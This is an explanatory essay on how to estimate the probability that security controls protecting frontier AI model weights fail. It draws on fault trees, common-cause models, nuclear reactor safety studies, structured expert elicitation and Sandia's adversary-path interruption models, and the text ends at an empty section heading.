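# Estimating the reliability of security controls that protect frontier AI model weights

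## What it means to give a security control a reliability

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts to make an AI model perform well. In the largest language models they take up terabytes of storage, and they contain most of what the developer paid for. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, examined how developers might protect the weights of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the best of their day. It cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

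A developer restricts what its customers do with a model largely through controls on its own servers, such as filtering requests, logging use and closing accounts. These controls don't work on a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. The developer also can't recall the copy, because the thief can duplicate the file for free and pass it on. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

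A theft of model weights can't be undone, so it is useful to estimate beforehand how likely one is. A developer with a fixed security budget wants to know whether a second locked room or stricter staff vetting would reduce the risk of theft more. Governments want a standard to hold developers to. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) outlines an arrangement in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a predefined threshold. An insurer would have to estimate both the chance of a theft and its cost before pricing a policy. Whether anyone can estimate a theft probability well enough for these uses depends first on exactly what event that probability describes.

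### Adversary, period and success

A security control is any technical, physical or personnel measure meant to stop or detect an attack. Its reliability is the probability that it works against a stated adversary over a stated period. Engineers define the reliability of a pump in much the same way, as the probability that it works for a given time. The definition for a security control also includes an adversary because attackers look for weaknesses, unlike the heat and wear that make a pump fail.

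Atkinson, in *Creating Event Trees to Help Measure Control Effectiveness*, a post for the Center for Internet Security, starts from the premise that no control is fully effective and advises each organisation to measure its own failure probabilities over time. He works through an example with an event tree, a diagram that runs forward from a starting event through the successive points at which controls may hold or fail. His three steps end in a 71 percent chance of success for the defender and a 29 percent chance of failure. (Three equal steps of about 89 percent each would multiply to the same result.)

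A figure of 29 percent would be dreadful against a curious amateur but might be an achievement against a state intelligence service. For this reason, RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, with a security level to match each. The period matters just as much, because a 1 percent chance of theft per year, if it stays constant, becomes nearly 10 percent over a decade.

A control's reliability also depends on its success criterion, which is often defined badly. If an intruder copies a tenth of the weights, or copies all of them in encrypted form without the key, the criterion determines whether the control has failed. If an alarm sounds an hour after the last byte has left, a control meant to detect theft has worked, but one meant to prevent it has not. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in the NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, tell analysts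 to write down what counts as success before they define failure. Their example is a cooling system that needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, so that failure means the loss of any two pumps within that time. They add that analysts define the failure incorrectly "a surprising number of times".

The boundary of the system needs the same care. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a telephone on a desk. The system might be the instrument alone, the instrument and the wall socket, the lines outside as well, or the whole national network. The right choice depends on whether the complaint is a quiet bell or static on the line. For model weights, the analyst must decide whether to include the backups, the cloud provider's machines and the contractors who maintain them. A low probability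 of theft from the main data centre does not mean the weights are secure if another copy sits outside the boundary.

The security field has been slow to settle these definitions. In *Model-based Evaluation*, a doctoral thesis that applies reliability theory to security, Alaboodi (2013) observes that engineers of dependable systems agree on what failure means, while security researchers define it case by case. As a result, he says, a reliability engineer can calculate what a spare component contributes, but a security engineer cannot do the same for a spare firewall.

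### Attempt, success and the sum of many attempts

People use "the probability of theft" for different quantities, which are easier to distinguish in terms of campaigns. A campaign is one sustained attempt by one adversary to steal the weights. The attempt probability is the chance that a given adversary launches a campaign in a given year. The success probability is the chance that a campaign, once launched, ends in theft. The aggregate probability is the chance that at least one of many campaigns succeeds.

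Some illustrative numbers show how far apart these can lie. Let one adversary have a 0.3 chance of launching a campaign this year and a 0.02 chance of succeeding if it does. The chance that this adversary steals the weights this year is 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.006. Now let ten adversaries each launch a campaign, every one with the same 0.02 chance of success. If the campaigns are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

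1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The probability of theft could correctly be reported as 0.6, 2 or 18 percent, depending on how it is defined. The reliability of the controls directly affects the 2 percent figure, which is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The probability of an attempt depends mostly on how much somebody wants the model, although strong defences may also deter attempts. A year without a theft is weak evidence about the controls, because it may only mean that nobody capable tried.

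The calculation also assumes that the ten adversaries succeed or fail independently. If all ten would rely on the same weakness, and that weakness is either present or absent, they succeed or fail together and the aggregate probability stays at 0.02. Shared causes therefore lower the chance that at least one of several events happens, but they raise the chance that all of them happen. When controls are stacked one behind another, a shared cause of failure makes it more likely that they all fail than it would be if their failures were independent.

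### Fault trees

Engineers in the US aerospace and missile programmes developed the fault tree in the early 1960s to calculate how a system's failure depends on the failures of its parts. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, NASA turned to qualitative methods after an early estimate of the chance of sending astronauts to the moon and returning them safely was unacceptably low, and relied on them until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

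A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise the analyst to take very small steps. If no water comes from a tap, the immediate cause is either a blocked tap or no water reaching it. A burst main down the road is several steps further back, and an analyst who jumps straight to it may overlook a closed valve. The steps end at basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Going too deep makes the tree more detailed but less accurate. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a valve has over a hundred parts, and that data on individual parts are scarce.

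Gates join the events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur. When the inputs are independent, its probability is their product:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does. Its probability, again for independent inputs, is 1 minus the product of the complements, a complement being the chance that an event does not happen:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

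That is the formula for the ten campaigns above, with two inputs in place of ten.

A small tree with invented numbers uses both gates. The top event is that a complete, usable copy of the weights leaves the developer's control during one campaign. The copy can leave over the network, which requires that the attacker gains access to the internal systems (probability 0.1) and that the monitoring of outgoing traffic fails (0.05), or an insider can carry it out (0.002). The AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for the network route. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.995 × 0.998 = 0.00699 for the top event.

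For larger trees, analysts list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Here there are two: access together with failed monitoring, and the insider alone. Access, failed monitoring and an insider together would also produce a theft, but that combination is not minimal because the theft would still occur without some of those events. When the probabilities are small, the top event's probability is close to the sum of the minimal cut sets' probabilities, here 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this approximation accurate when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1.

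The list is often more useful than the total. Halving the chance of network access brings the total down to 0.0045, while halving the insider's probability brings it down only to 0.006, even though the insider needs no accomplice and no second failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events contributed more than nine-tenths of the top event's probability. A developer can use such a ranking without trusting the probabilities to the third decimal place.

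### When one event defeats several controls

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several controls gives the probability that they all fail together only if the controls are independent. Three independent controls that each fail once in a thousand campaigns would all fail together once in a billion. But controls in one organisation are seldom independent. They may run the same software or have the same administrator, which makes them vulnerable to a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several controls at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of check valves that are installed backwards and not tested afterwards. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undermine redundancy, because the backups fail along with the part they were meant to replace.

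The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include shared causes of failure in a fault tree. It assumes that a fraction beta of a component's failures have causes that also make all its identical counterparts fail. If the component fails with probability p, it fails together with them with probability beta × p and alone with probability (1 − beta) × p.

Suppose a store encrypts the weights so that any two of three keys unlock them, and three people hold one key each. For illustration, assume a campaign has a 0.01 probability of obtaining each key. The minimal cut sets are the three possible pairs of keys. If the thefts are independent, the attacker gets exactly two keys with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 and all three with probability 0.01³, for a total of about 0.0003, or one campaign in 3,300.

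Now let beta be 0.1, so that one tenth of the probability of a key being stolen comes from causes that expose all three keys, perhaps because the holders all use the same flawed model of hardware device. This adds a fourth minimal cut set, a single event with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each key keeps a separate theft probability of 0.009, and the two-of-three calculation then gives about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the result under independence, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of it.

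The obvious response is to require all three keys. The table shows the theft probability per campaign for both designs, with each key's own theft probability fixed at 0.01.

| Beta | Any two keys suffice | All three keys needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

If the keys are independent, adding a third cuts the risk by a factor of about 300. With beta at 0.1, it cuts the risk by only a fifth. Protecting each key better helps more. If every key becomes ten times harder to obtain and beta stays at 0.1, the risk of the two-key design falls by a factor of about 12, compared with 100 under independence. Making the keys less alike lowers beta itself, which neither of the other measures does.

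The answer therefore depends on beta, which is hard to estimate. Data are scarce even for industrial machinery. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission study called the data on common-cause failures "extremely sparse" and tested methods of estimating beta on simulated failures, because there were too few real ones to judge the methods by. The model is also crude, because it only covers shared causes that make every device fail. It leaves out a flaw in exactly two of the three key devices, even though a thief needs only two keys. More elaborate models allow for groups of different sizes failing together, but they require more data.

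Attackers make the difficulty worse. In a machine, beta describes how often a shared defect appears by chance, but an adversary who learns of a shared defect in a security system will use it by preference, so the effective beta rises with the adversary's skill. The ground rules that Stamatelatos and colleagues set out for aerospace exclude human errors of commission, in which somebody takes an unforeseen action, because the range of such actions is almost unlimited, yet an attack consists almost entirely of them. Their warning about very small results applies even more strongly to security. They write that a top-event probability of one in a billion or lower is "fictitious" and generally means that the analyst has not found the more likely routes.

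### Why analysts ask experts

Analysts need a source for the numbers at the bottom of the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the possible sources from records of the actual component in actual use down to standard handbooks, and they turn to expert opinion where the available data do not fit, as often happens with human error. For the theft of model weights, the higher-ranked sources offer little data. Few thefts are recorded, victims keep quiet about attacks and may never notice the most skilful ones, and the systems are so new that last year's records may describe hardware and software no longer in use. Alaboodi recounts a dispute over whether past attacks can inform such estimates at all. Some researchers hold that old vulnerabilities are not a valid sample of future ones, while others reply that sceptics could have said the same of mortality statistics in the early days of life insurance.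 The comparison is partly fair, but insurers had records of many deaths. Analysts of weight theft lack such records, so they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. Touzet and colleagues, citing the lack of historical data on AI, recommend it for AI risk models on condition that analysts check the experts' calibration.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an expert gives each of 200 controls a 5 percent chance of failure and about ten fail, the expert is well calibrated at 5 percent; if forty fail, the expert is badly overconfident in the controls. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration, since a theft in the year after a 1 percent forecast may be bad luck. Vesely and colleagues similarly distinguish a good decision, which turns out well, from a correct one,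 which was right on the information available. An expert also needs to tell stronger controls from weaker ones. Someone who knows that one control in twenty fails, and answers "5 percent" for every control without examining any, will be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. Analysts can test an expert before the events occur by asking seed questions, whose answers the analysts already know or will soon know, and scoring the replies. The score is informative about model weights only if skill on the seed questions carries over to predicting the theft of weights, and there are hardly any known answers with which to check that.

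## Nuclear power plants: fault trees filled with expert probabilities

In the early 1970s nuclear engineers had the same shortage of records. The roughly 50 commercial power reactors in the United States had logged some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and no core had melted. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated them, wanted to know how likely a meltdown was. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believed he could do better by calculating the probabilities of many chains of component failures and adding them up. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Commission, came to accept the idea but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till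 we really know how?"

Sixty people worked on the study for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The newly founded Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the project before it ended and published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its document number.

### From valves to a core melt

A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and it melts if nothing carries the heat away. Rasmussen's team started from initial failures, such as a burst coolant pipe, and used event trees to trace what could happen next, including whether the emergency pumps started and whether the containment building held. The trees produced thousands of accident paths. To estimate the probability at each branch, the team drew a fault tree of the relevant safety system and worked down to pumps, valves, wiring and operators' mistakes.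 This breakdown helped because there were plenty of records of stuck valves, but no statistics on whole emergency cooling systems failing in an accident.

Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the fault tree gives the emergency cooling a 1 in 100 chance of failing (both numbers are invented). If the break does not itself damage the cooling system, this sequence causes a meltdown once in a million reactor-years.

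The component figures fill an appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975). For one of its sources, the team went through the 1972 incident reports of 17 plants that had operated all year. It started from about 700 failures and anomalies and kept the 303 that concerned safety equipment. To get a failure rate, it divided the number of failures by the number of plants, the average number of such components in a plant and the hours in a year. If 17 plants had 20 valves of one type each and reported 17 failures between them (again invented numbers), the rate would be

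17 / (17 × 20 × 8,760) ≈ 0.000006 per hour.

One year of data from 17 plants was too little, so the team added data from the armed forces, NASA and general industry. Estimates from these sources often differed by a factor of ten and sometimes by a factor of a hundred. For each component, the team chose a range of values that it thought was 90 percent likely to contain the right one. For example, the range for the probability that an emergency diesel generator would fail to start when needed was 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. People with experience of reliability work and plant operation decided how much weight to give each source. This was the study's expert judgement, and it was fairly informal.

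The study then converted each range into a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The median of such a distribution is the geometric mean of the range's two ends, about 3 in 100 for the diesel. The average is higher, about 2.7 times the median when the range spans a factor of a hundred. Some readers later mistook the study's medians for averages and concluded that it predicted fewer failures than it did.

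WASH-1400 put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. For a hundred reactors, the central estimate is 1 in 200 per year. Most melts would harm few people. The executive summary put the yearly chance that a hundred reactors would cause an accident killing a thousand or more people at 1 in a million, and gave about the same chance for a meteor killing that many.

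### The Lewis review

That comparison drew much of the attention, and criticism of the study was so heavy that in 1977 the Commission asked a panel that included earlier critics and defenders to examine it. The panel's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called fault trees and event trees sound, since they only put logic into practice. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. They did not have time to work out a better one.

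Their most damaging example concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down by sliding into the core. The team needed the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail in a boiling water reactor. One rod alone failed with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If the rods are independent, all three fail together with a probability of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If one in every hundred failures of a single rod takes the others with it, the answer is one in a million (10⁻⁶). That second assumption is the beta-factor model with beta at 0.01. The team had no way to choose between the two, so it took their geometric mean:

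√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind". Independence was an absurd lower bound, and there was no evidence that the true value lay midway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale. Their ordinary average is 5 in 10 million, 500 times the logarithmic midpoint. The choice of averaging method, made because data on shared causes were lacking, therefore changed the answer more than any plausible error in the failure rate of a single rod would have.

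The reviewers preferred a later estimate by the Commission's own staff. In 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, one shutdown system had turned out to be inoperable, during a test in Germany. With monthly tests, a failed system goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance of its being out of order when needed is about

1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006,

four to five times the WASH-1400 figure. One observed failure is very thin evidence, but it was evidence about the whole system, shared causes included.

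The reviewers were much less worried about the use of opinion itself. They pointed out that racetrack odds are also subjective probabilities, and that over the long run they agree remarkably well with the results. Rasmussen's team had used guesses only for single steps, made by people who knew events of that type, and had not simply guessed the probability of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues asked for special caution where no experience existed, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. They preferred bounds where data were too poor for a single figure, and advised against using the method for absolute probabilities unless the data were adequate.

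The members could not agree on completeness. No tree can list every accident, so the practical question was whether the missing ones could at least double the total. Since 1975 nobody had shown that a newly found accident path would do that. Some members still had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that any analysis of such a complex system could put the summed probability well below what experience alone could support. The study had also analysed only two reactors in detail before extending its results to a hundred. Many of the others lacked an automatic pump cut-off that had lowered one calculated accident probability tenfold.

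In its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report (WASH-1400)* (1979), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity companies' Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the study's results were optimistic by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were probably quite pessimistic. The institute had an interest in defending nuclear power, and its claim does little to answer the reviewers, who had objected to the width of the error margin.

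Two months after the Commission's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators had misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's priorities did not reflect this. The ranking had been useful, but the accident doesn't settle whether the total melt probability was right. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time is nearly one in five.

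### How NUREG-1150 questioned its experts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next large study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants and treated expert opinion much more carefully. Critics had faulted the first draft, in 1987, for using opinion too loosely, so the staff adopted a formal procedure for it. After a second draft in April 1989, the Commission sent the study to a review committee that included Rasmussen.

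The staff first selected the questions that mattered to the total risk and that they could not answer with data or accepted computer models. They gave these questions to expert panels and handled the remaining inputs themselves. There were seven panels of three to ten specialists each, drawn from industry, universities, and the Commission and its contractors. The staff mixed backgrounds because engineers from one laboratory may share the same mistaken model.

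Specialists in decision analysis then trained the experts to state their opinions as probability distributions and warned them about common errors, above all giving ranges that are too narrow. The staff presented each issue with a suggested decomposition, a way to split it into smaller questions. For example, an expert may have no useful sense of how likely the containment building is to survive when a molten core breaks out of its vessel, but can say something about the pressure in the vessel at the time, how much molten material it ejects, how much hydrogen burns and how much pressure the building can withstand. Experts could replace the suggested decomposition with their own. They went away to read, study the issue and run calculations, then met again to present and argue their conclusions.

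An analyst trained in probability, usually accompanied by a specialist in the subject, interviewed each expert privately so that nobody had to defend an estimate in front of colleagues. The interviewers recorded the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) documents the results for events inside the reactor vessel.

The staff then combined each expert's partial answers into a distribution for the whole issue and averaged the distributions across the panel, weighting every expert equally. The choice of average matters here, as it did for the control rods, because high estimates pull up an ordinary average more than a geometric mean. If one expert gives a failure a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.1, the ordinary average is about 0.05 and the geometric mean is 0.01.

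Finally, the analysts carried this uncertainty through the trees by Latin hypercube sampling. For the Surry plant in Virginia, they varied about 130 inputs and ran the full calculation 200 times. The method divides each input's distribution into 200 slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and randomly combines the values of different inputs across the runs. This ensures that the runs include a value from the top slice of every input, which ordinary random sampling would miss 37 percent of the time for any given input. Low-probability risks often depend on such extreme values.

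For accidents that start inside the Surry plant, NUREG-1150 gave a median core-damage frequency of about 1 in 43,000 per year, with a 5th percentile of 1 in 147,000 and a 95th of 1 in 7,700. Those two percentiles differ by a factor of 19, while WASH-1400's margin of a factor of five in either direction spans a factor of 25. The far more careful elicitation therefore produced a range no wider than the one the Lewis panel had called too small. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure was meant for many plants and the later one is for a single plant. NUREG-1150 also warned readers to treat frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per year with caution, because the analysts might have left some events out.

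The procedure also gave habitually overconfident experts the same weight as other experts. The staff trained the experts but never scored them.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft in the Netherlands, described a way to score experts in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). In his classical model, experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions from their own field. For each question, they give three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their uncertainty. An expert whose 5th percentile is 20 thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below 20.

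The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile in 5 percent of cases, between the 5th and 50th in 45 percent, between the 50th and 95th in another 45 percent, and above the 95th in the last 5 percent. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the shares observed on N seed questions sᵢ. The distance between them is

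I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where a band with no answers contributes zero. For a well-calibrated expert and a large number of independent questions, 2N × I(s, p) follows a known curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability of a value at least as large as the one observed:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p)).

The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. A score near 1 is good, and a score of 0.001 means that such an expert would do this badly only about once in a thousand times.

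An expert could get a respectable calibration score with ranges so wide that they are no help to anybody, so Cooke added an information score. For each question the analyst sets a background range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus a margin of usually 10 percent at each end. If rᵢ is the share of this range that lies in an expert's band i, the information on that question is

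Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

and the analyst averages it over the questions. Narrow ranges score higher. (For quantities that span many powers of ten, the analyst measures the shares on a logarithmic scale.) An expert's weight is calibration times information, divided by the total so that all the weights add up to 1. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score, below which the weight is zero, and choose the minimum that gives the best score to the combined answer.

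Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, with invented results. The true value falls outside expert A's 90 percent range twice, outside B's four times and outside C's six times. For A, with one miss at each end and four answers in each middle band, the distance is

2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044.

Multiplied by 2N = 20 this gives 0.89, and the chi-square distribution turns that into a calibration score of 0.83.

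For the information score, take one question with a background range from 0 to 100. A's percentiles are 20, 40 and 70, so the bands cover 20, 20, 30 and 30 percent of the range:

0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) ≈ 0.39.

B answers 30, 40 and 55, and C answers 36, 40 and 45. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume each expert's information is the same on all ten questions.

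| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.098 | 0.23 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.86 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

C sounds the most precise but gets almost no weight. Information scores differ by a factor of five here and calibration scores by a factor of several hundred, so calibration determines the ranking. Suppose the three experts then estimate the probability that some pressure exceeds a safe limit, and A says 10 percent, B 2 percent and C 0.1 percent. The combined estimate is 4 percent with equal weights and 8 percent with the performance weights.

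On only ten questions, B missed four times where one miss was expected and still scored 0.10, above the 0.05 that analysts often use as a minimum. With twenty questions and the same proportions, B's score would drop to 0.006.

### Does weighting by performance help?

Weights fitted to a set of seed questions will look good on those same questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. For a fairer test, they set the weights on 80 percent of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

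Performance weighting won on the product of calibration and information. Its answers were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Somebody planning a research budget may be happy with a sharper answer that is slightly less well calibrated. For the probability of a disaster, however, a range that is too narrow is the fault that the Lewis panel found in WASH-1400, so the case for equal weights is stronger than 26 out of 33 suggests.

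In *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) extended the data to 530 experts and 580 seed questions and compared ways of producing a single best estimate. Compared with the simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of their combined distributions was 46 percent better with equal weights and 65 percent better with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for whole distributions. They also shuffled experts at random between panels and found that luck could not plausibly produce differences in performance as large as the real ones.

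Critics have disputed these tests. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, left out one seed question at a time, predicted it from the others, and found no significant advantage for performance weighting in 14 studies. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting that same question. In response, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) split the questions in many different ways and found that performance weighting did better.

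Another complaint is that experts can game the scoring, as the example above shows. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contain all ten true values, five on each side of the median, gets a calibration score of only 0.55, because 90 percent ranges should sometimes miss. The same expert could raise the score to 0.83 by giving absurd answers to two questions, one too high and one too low. This incentive weakens as the number of questions grows.

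These tests all use some seed questions to predict performance on others, so none of them shows that skill on seed questions carries over to the questions of interest. For example, an engineer who knows the burst pressure of steel pipes may still be unable to predict how a molten core will behave.

### Delphi and IDEA

Two other procedures rely more on the group than on scores. One is Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. The experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's anonymous answers and often the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. After a few rounds, the organiser usually reports the median. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from deciding the result, but the answers tend to converge even if the group has learned nothing, so people can easily mistake agreement for accuracy.

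*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes a method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. To estimate a quantity, each expert first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts compare and discuss their answers, mainly to find out whether they understood the question in the same way and know the same facts. Each expert then gives a second, private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. The organiser can also combine IDEA with Cooke's model by including seed questions and weighting the experts by their scores.

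### Components with a record

Reactor analysts asked experts to fill gaps in fault trees that already contained a good deal of data. Plants tested many safety components about once a month and reported failures. Pumps in Virginia and Illinois behaved similarly enough for analysts to combine their records, and analysts could correct a US estimate after a single shutdown system proved faulty in Germany. They could also use the records to test experts on seed questions similar to the ones they needed answered. The method was weakest for failures with a shared cause, and WASH-1400 made its worst errors there.

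These estimates depend on the future resembling the past. That is a fair assumption for valves, but a saboteur might wait until a valve's backup is out for repair before disabling it. Rasmussen's team judged that nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence, so it left sabotage out of its calculation. Lewis and colleagues criticized much else in the study but called this omission proper.

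## Nuclear materials: barriers, guards and an adversary who chooses

People who guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium have to include deliberate attacks in their calculations, because stopping them is their job. In the 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began using probabilities to rate the physical protection of this material. Its methods treat a theft as a race between attackers and guards. The attackers have to get past a series of barriers, take the material and leave before the guards can detect the attack and arrive.

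### Detection in time

The analyst first draws an adversary sequence diagram, which shows the site as nested areas, from the public road to the vault, with a layer of protection around each. A layer has several elements, such as a gate, a fence and a wall, and the attackers must get through one element in every layer. Each element has a probability of detecting them and a delay, the time they need to get through it. A path is one choice of element per layer, so a site with four layers of three elements each has 3⁴ = 81 paths.

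On each path, the analyst looks for the critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm still gives the guards enough time to prevent the theft. A later alarm may help the police recover the material. In the following example, with invented numbers, the guards need 300 seconds to arrive.

| Sensor | Probability of detection | Time the attackers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 0.5 | 470 seconds |
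| Building door | 0.7 | 450 seconds |
| Inner door | 0.8 | 360 seconds |
| Vault | 0.9 | 240 seconds |

The critical detection point is the inner door. The vault has the best sensor on the path, but an alarm there would bring the guards a minute too late to prevent the theft. If the first three sensors work independently, they all miss the attackers with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. If an alarm from any of them always brings the guards in time, the probability of interruption is 0.97. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines the probability of interruption as the probability that the guards arrive before the attackers have completed their task.

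The diagram also helps the site decide where to put a new barrier. Another 70 seconds of delay inside the vault would leave 310 seconds after the vault's alarm, enough for the guards to arrive. The vault's sensor could then detect the attackers in time, which would reduce the probability of missing them from 0.03 to 0.003. Adding the 70 seconds outside the fence would not help, because nobody would yet know that an attack had started.

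Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that they stop the attackers once they have interrupted them. System effectiveness is the product of the two:

P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation).

With neutralisation at 0.8, this path's effectiveness is 0.97 × 0.8 ≈ 0.78, so the attackers succeed in 22 percent of campaigns. Perfect sensors would raise effectiveness only to 0.80, while guards who won nine fights in ten would raise it to 0.87.

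### The EASI model

The figure of 0.97 assumes that the guards always take exactly 300 seconds to respond. Sandia's EASI model (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) drops that assumption. The model is simple enough to run on a hand-held programmable calculator, which is how Bennett (1977) presented it in *EASI*. In a later Sandia training exercise, *Path Analysis* (2011), students use a spreadsheet version to find a path's critical detection point.

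In EASI an alarm requires two things: a sensor must detect the attackers, with probability P(D), and the guards must get the message, with probability P(C). For Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA (2014), P(C) also depends on whether the guard interprets the signal correctly. The model multiplies these by P(R|A), the probability that the guards arrive in time after an alarm. With a single sensor, the probability of interruption is

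P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A).

To find P(R|A), EASI assumes that the attackers' remaining time and the guards' response time each follow a bell curve. If their standard deviations are 48 and 36 seconds, the margin between the two times has a standard deviation of √(48² + 36²) = 60 seconds. At the inner door the guards have an average margin of 60 seconds, or one standard deviation, so they arrive in time with probability 0.84. At the vault they are 60 seconds late on average but arrive in time with probability 0.16. At the fence and the building door the probability is above 0.99.

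For a path with several sensors, the model takes each sensor in turn, calculates the chance that it is the first to detect the attackers and that the guards then arrive in time, and adds up the results. If every message gets through, the example gives

0.5 × 0.998 + 0.35 × 0.994 + 0.12 × 0.84 + 0.027 × 0.16 ≈ 0.95.

If one radio link carries every alarm and works 95 percent of the time, the chance of interrupting the attackers falls to 90 percent. With a separate link of the same quality for each sensor, it would be 94 percent, because a second alarm could get through where the first had failed. With the same sensors, the chance of not interrupting the attackers rises from 3 percent in the simple calculation to 10 percent with variable times and a shared radio link.

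### Inputs from tests and from judgement

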